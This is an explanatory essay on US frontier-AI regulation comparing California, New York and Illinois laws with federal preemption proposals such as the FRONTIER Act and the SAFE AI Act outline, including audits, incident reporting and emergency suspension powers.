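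OpenAI did not support California's SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but it backed the stronger New York and Illinois laws. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. A developer that operates in all three states can already write one framework for all of them, report incidents on New York's timetable and prepare for Illinois's auditors. None of the three laws gives developer B a reason to write a framework before its revenue grows.

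## Federal bills and the question of one national rule

A state can regulate an AI developer that works or sells within its borders, so a developer that wants to avoid a state's rules has to give up that state's market. California reaches most American frontier laboratories because they are based there, while New York and Illinois reach them mainly through their customers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farms in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

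Congress can bind developers in every state. It can also decide whether state rules survive, which lawyers call the question of preemption.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum but allows stricter state rules. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and employers in California must pay more than twice that. A federal ceiling overrides stricter state rules. A 1976 law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a patient hurt by a burst catheter could not sue its maker under state law, because federal regulators had approved the device.

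Suppose one state requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and Congress then passes an act that requires only a published safety framework. Developer P operates in that state and developer Q does no business there.

| | What P owes | What Q owes |
|---|---|---|
| No federal act | A yearly audit | Nothing |
| Federal floor | A published framework and a yearly audit | A published framework |
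| Federal ceiling | A published framework | A published framework |

Q has the same obligations under a floor as under a ceiling. The only difference is that a ceiling relieves P of the audit, which would save it $50 million a year at the price used in an earlier example. A floor is therefore enough for a company that wants the law to bind its competitors, and the company needs a different reason to justify a ceiling.

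The usual justification for one national rule is uniformity. Ten states might require P to use different audit methods, and California's legislature, which represents about one American in nine, would be making policy for many people who cannot vote for it. The three state laws on frontier AI have not yet caused much of this trouble, because a developer can still satisfy them all with one framework.

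A ceiling may also be necessary to win enough votes for a federal bill. If Congress would otherwise pass nothing, it could be reasonable to give up P's audit in order to bind Q. But almost every American frontier developer is already subject to California law, so there are few companies like Q, and the exchange is worthwhile only if the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they replace.

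### The order against state AI laws

President Trump first tried to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

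The order imposed no safety duty on any developer. It also could not repeal a state law, since only Congress or a court can displace one. The task force can argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce, but the pork case makes that argument harder to win. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

The order also asked for a legislative proposal for a single national framework. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their own draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework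 yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to publish a report on each new model and to notify the Commerce Department of serious incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

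Heavier duties would apply to a company that took in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These are a published framework, a yearly outside audit and an entry in a public register. Startup B from the previous section, with $100 million in revenue, would need a framework if it had spent $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with no sales would not need one, even with billions from investors.

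Each developer would write its own framework, as in California, but a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements within 180 days. Demanding requirements would deal with SB 53's main weakness, which is that a vague framework is easy to obey. The drafting needs work, however, because a developer could argue that it owes no fine for falling short of the minimum. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes frameworks as "conforming to" the requirements, but the bill's list of what a framework must contain does not mention them, and the penalty applies to breaches of the section containing that list.

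The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, a point SB 53 leaves open. Courts could also order a developer to comply, which matters more than the fine when a release is worth $200 million a month.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, not just whether it followed its own plan. But the bill treats measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $1 billion. It would pass even if a $10 million test would halve the risk. Under a better standard, the verifier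 would also check whether the developer had skipped precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

If the verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to say what it will do about it. The bill sets no fine for failing to fix the weakness, though later regulations might require a fix in some circumstances. Otherwise the scheme works like a comply-or-explain rule with an expert reviewer, since the company must also publish the verifier's report with sensitive details removed.

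The developer would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. The bill has some safeguards against lenient verifiers, including conflict-of-interest rules and reports that go to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, so the threat of being sued by victims would do little to discourage leniency.

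### Who could stop a model

Developers would not need approval before releasing a model. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers. The power would cover development and internal use as well as sales.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Courts could not normally review it until the secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and need new findings to continue. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison.

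This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On 2 June the White House issued an order on AI cybersecurity that, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, expressly rejected compulsory licensing. Officials still restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. Under the bill, a developer facing such a restriction would at least receive written reasons and a hearing.

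The bill's weak point is the office in charge. The secretary of commerce alone would choose the under secretary, and the bill provides no general budget for the job. This is the main criticism in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong. The president can also dismiss the secretary at will, so a developer the White House favours might have little to fear from an emergency order.

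### What the states would lose

The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they mean. California might argue that the bill does not cover duties in force since January 2026, because they are not "new."

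The ban in this clause protects everyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore could not require a safety report from a smaller developer, and the federal government would not. California's legislators expected that models behind the frontier might one day need rules, and this clause would stop the state from writing the mildest kind.

The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that time, SB 53's framework requirement could be gone before a federal one applied. And if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties on free-speech grounds, as xAI hopes one will do to a California law, the bill would not automatically restore the state laws.

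States would keep their general laws, as well as rules on child safety, government purchasing and companies that use AI systems. California could continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI. It could probably even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, since such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. The bill would displace the more cautious state laws but might still allow stricter ones.

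The narrower clause won some support. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backed the bill. But in a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

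### Two proposals on one day

On 19 November, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state rules in force. They would also add corrective orders, which direct a developer to fix a fault. If a verifier's findings can justify such an order, it would offer a step between a critical report, which a company may ignore, and a suspension, which is reserved for emergencies. The revisions will change the bill only if a committee adopts them or the sponsors introduce a new version.

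On the same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legal text.

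| | Who is covered | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release | State rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | No developers | Nobody | Nobody | Federal lawsuits and loss of some funding |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for big spenders | Developers, above a federal minimum | The secretary of commerce, in an emergency | Displaced in three areas; the November revisions would keep stricter ones |
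| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Developers write frameworks under federal requirements | The federal government, in serious and immediate danger | Stricter rules stay |

A federal floor still leaves room for disputes about which rule is stricter. Illinois might require an audit of a company that earns $600 million a year but has spent less than $1 billion on AI, while the FRONTIER Act would not. The Illinois rule would be stricter because it covers more companies, even if the federal audit goes deeper. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by letting both rules apply unless a company cannot obey both.

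### What the laboratories asked for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a blueprint for federal law around June 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that all three had walked back or worked around their own safety commitments. Each proposal is therefore worth comparing with the company's own record.

The first stage of Google's plan for a self-regulatory body would require little new of Google. SB 53 already requires the company to follow its published framework, and by the end of September it had promised the White House an outside auditor. The main new requirement would be that the auditor report to someone outside the company. Google's largest rivals had accepted most of the same duties, so the first stage would mainly impose new duties on companies that reach the frontier later and on those, like Microsoft and Amazon, that stayed out of the accord.

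*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques another blueprint, apparently OpenAI's. That blueprint's main proposal is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before each release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI having enough staff. The institute also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors from nothing, since the government could test the models of about five laboratories itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

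OpenAI already gives CAISI early access to its models under a voluntary agreement. If the blueprint is OpenAI's, it would require competitors to do the same and limit how long the government could delay OpenAI's own releases. After the delay to GPT-5.6, a firm deadline would benefit the company considerably.

Anthropic also asked for measures that go beyond what it already does. In June it proposed that evaluators draw on pooled funding, and in July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency with the power to block releases from its first day. No such agency can block Anthropic's models now. Anthropic had blamed its competitors' speed when it weakened its pause pledge, so a rule that slowed everyone would remove its stated reason for doing so. Self-interest could still play a part, because a company with a large safety staff would pass a government test more easily than a rival without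 one.

In 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own requirements, which would have reduced OpenAI's duties without binding companies that had not made such commitments. It later supported the New York and Illinois laws, which did bind its competitors, though it hopes such laws will grow into a single national standard. This evidence is consistent with companies wanting the law to require their own practices of everyone and to require nothing more.

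### After the November elections

The midterm elections left the two main obstacles to a federal law in place. Neither party has the 60 Senate seats normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump, whose veto only two thirds of both chambers can override, remains in office until January 2029. His administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements to compulsory rules.

Time is also short, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again in the next one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by early September beyond its referral to two House committees in July, and the SAFE AI Act is not yet a bill.

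Support for federal duties crosses party lines, as the sponsors of both proposals show, but preemption is more divisive. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft could have displaced several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier models. Trahan's move to a floor should win over some people who want to keep those laws, but it gives up what many companies and the White House most wanted from Congress. The most plausible compromise is probably a law with strong federal duties and a ceiling that applies only to the models those duties cover. It should displace state rules only once the federal ones are in force.

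States are adding rules. Two more state laws take effect in January, and on 18 November California published recommendations that, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, include baseline safety standards set by the state and a power to shut models down in an emergency. Each new state duty makes a federal ceiling more valuable to companies and increases what the public would give up under one, so a deal will be harder to reach the longer Congress waits.
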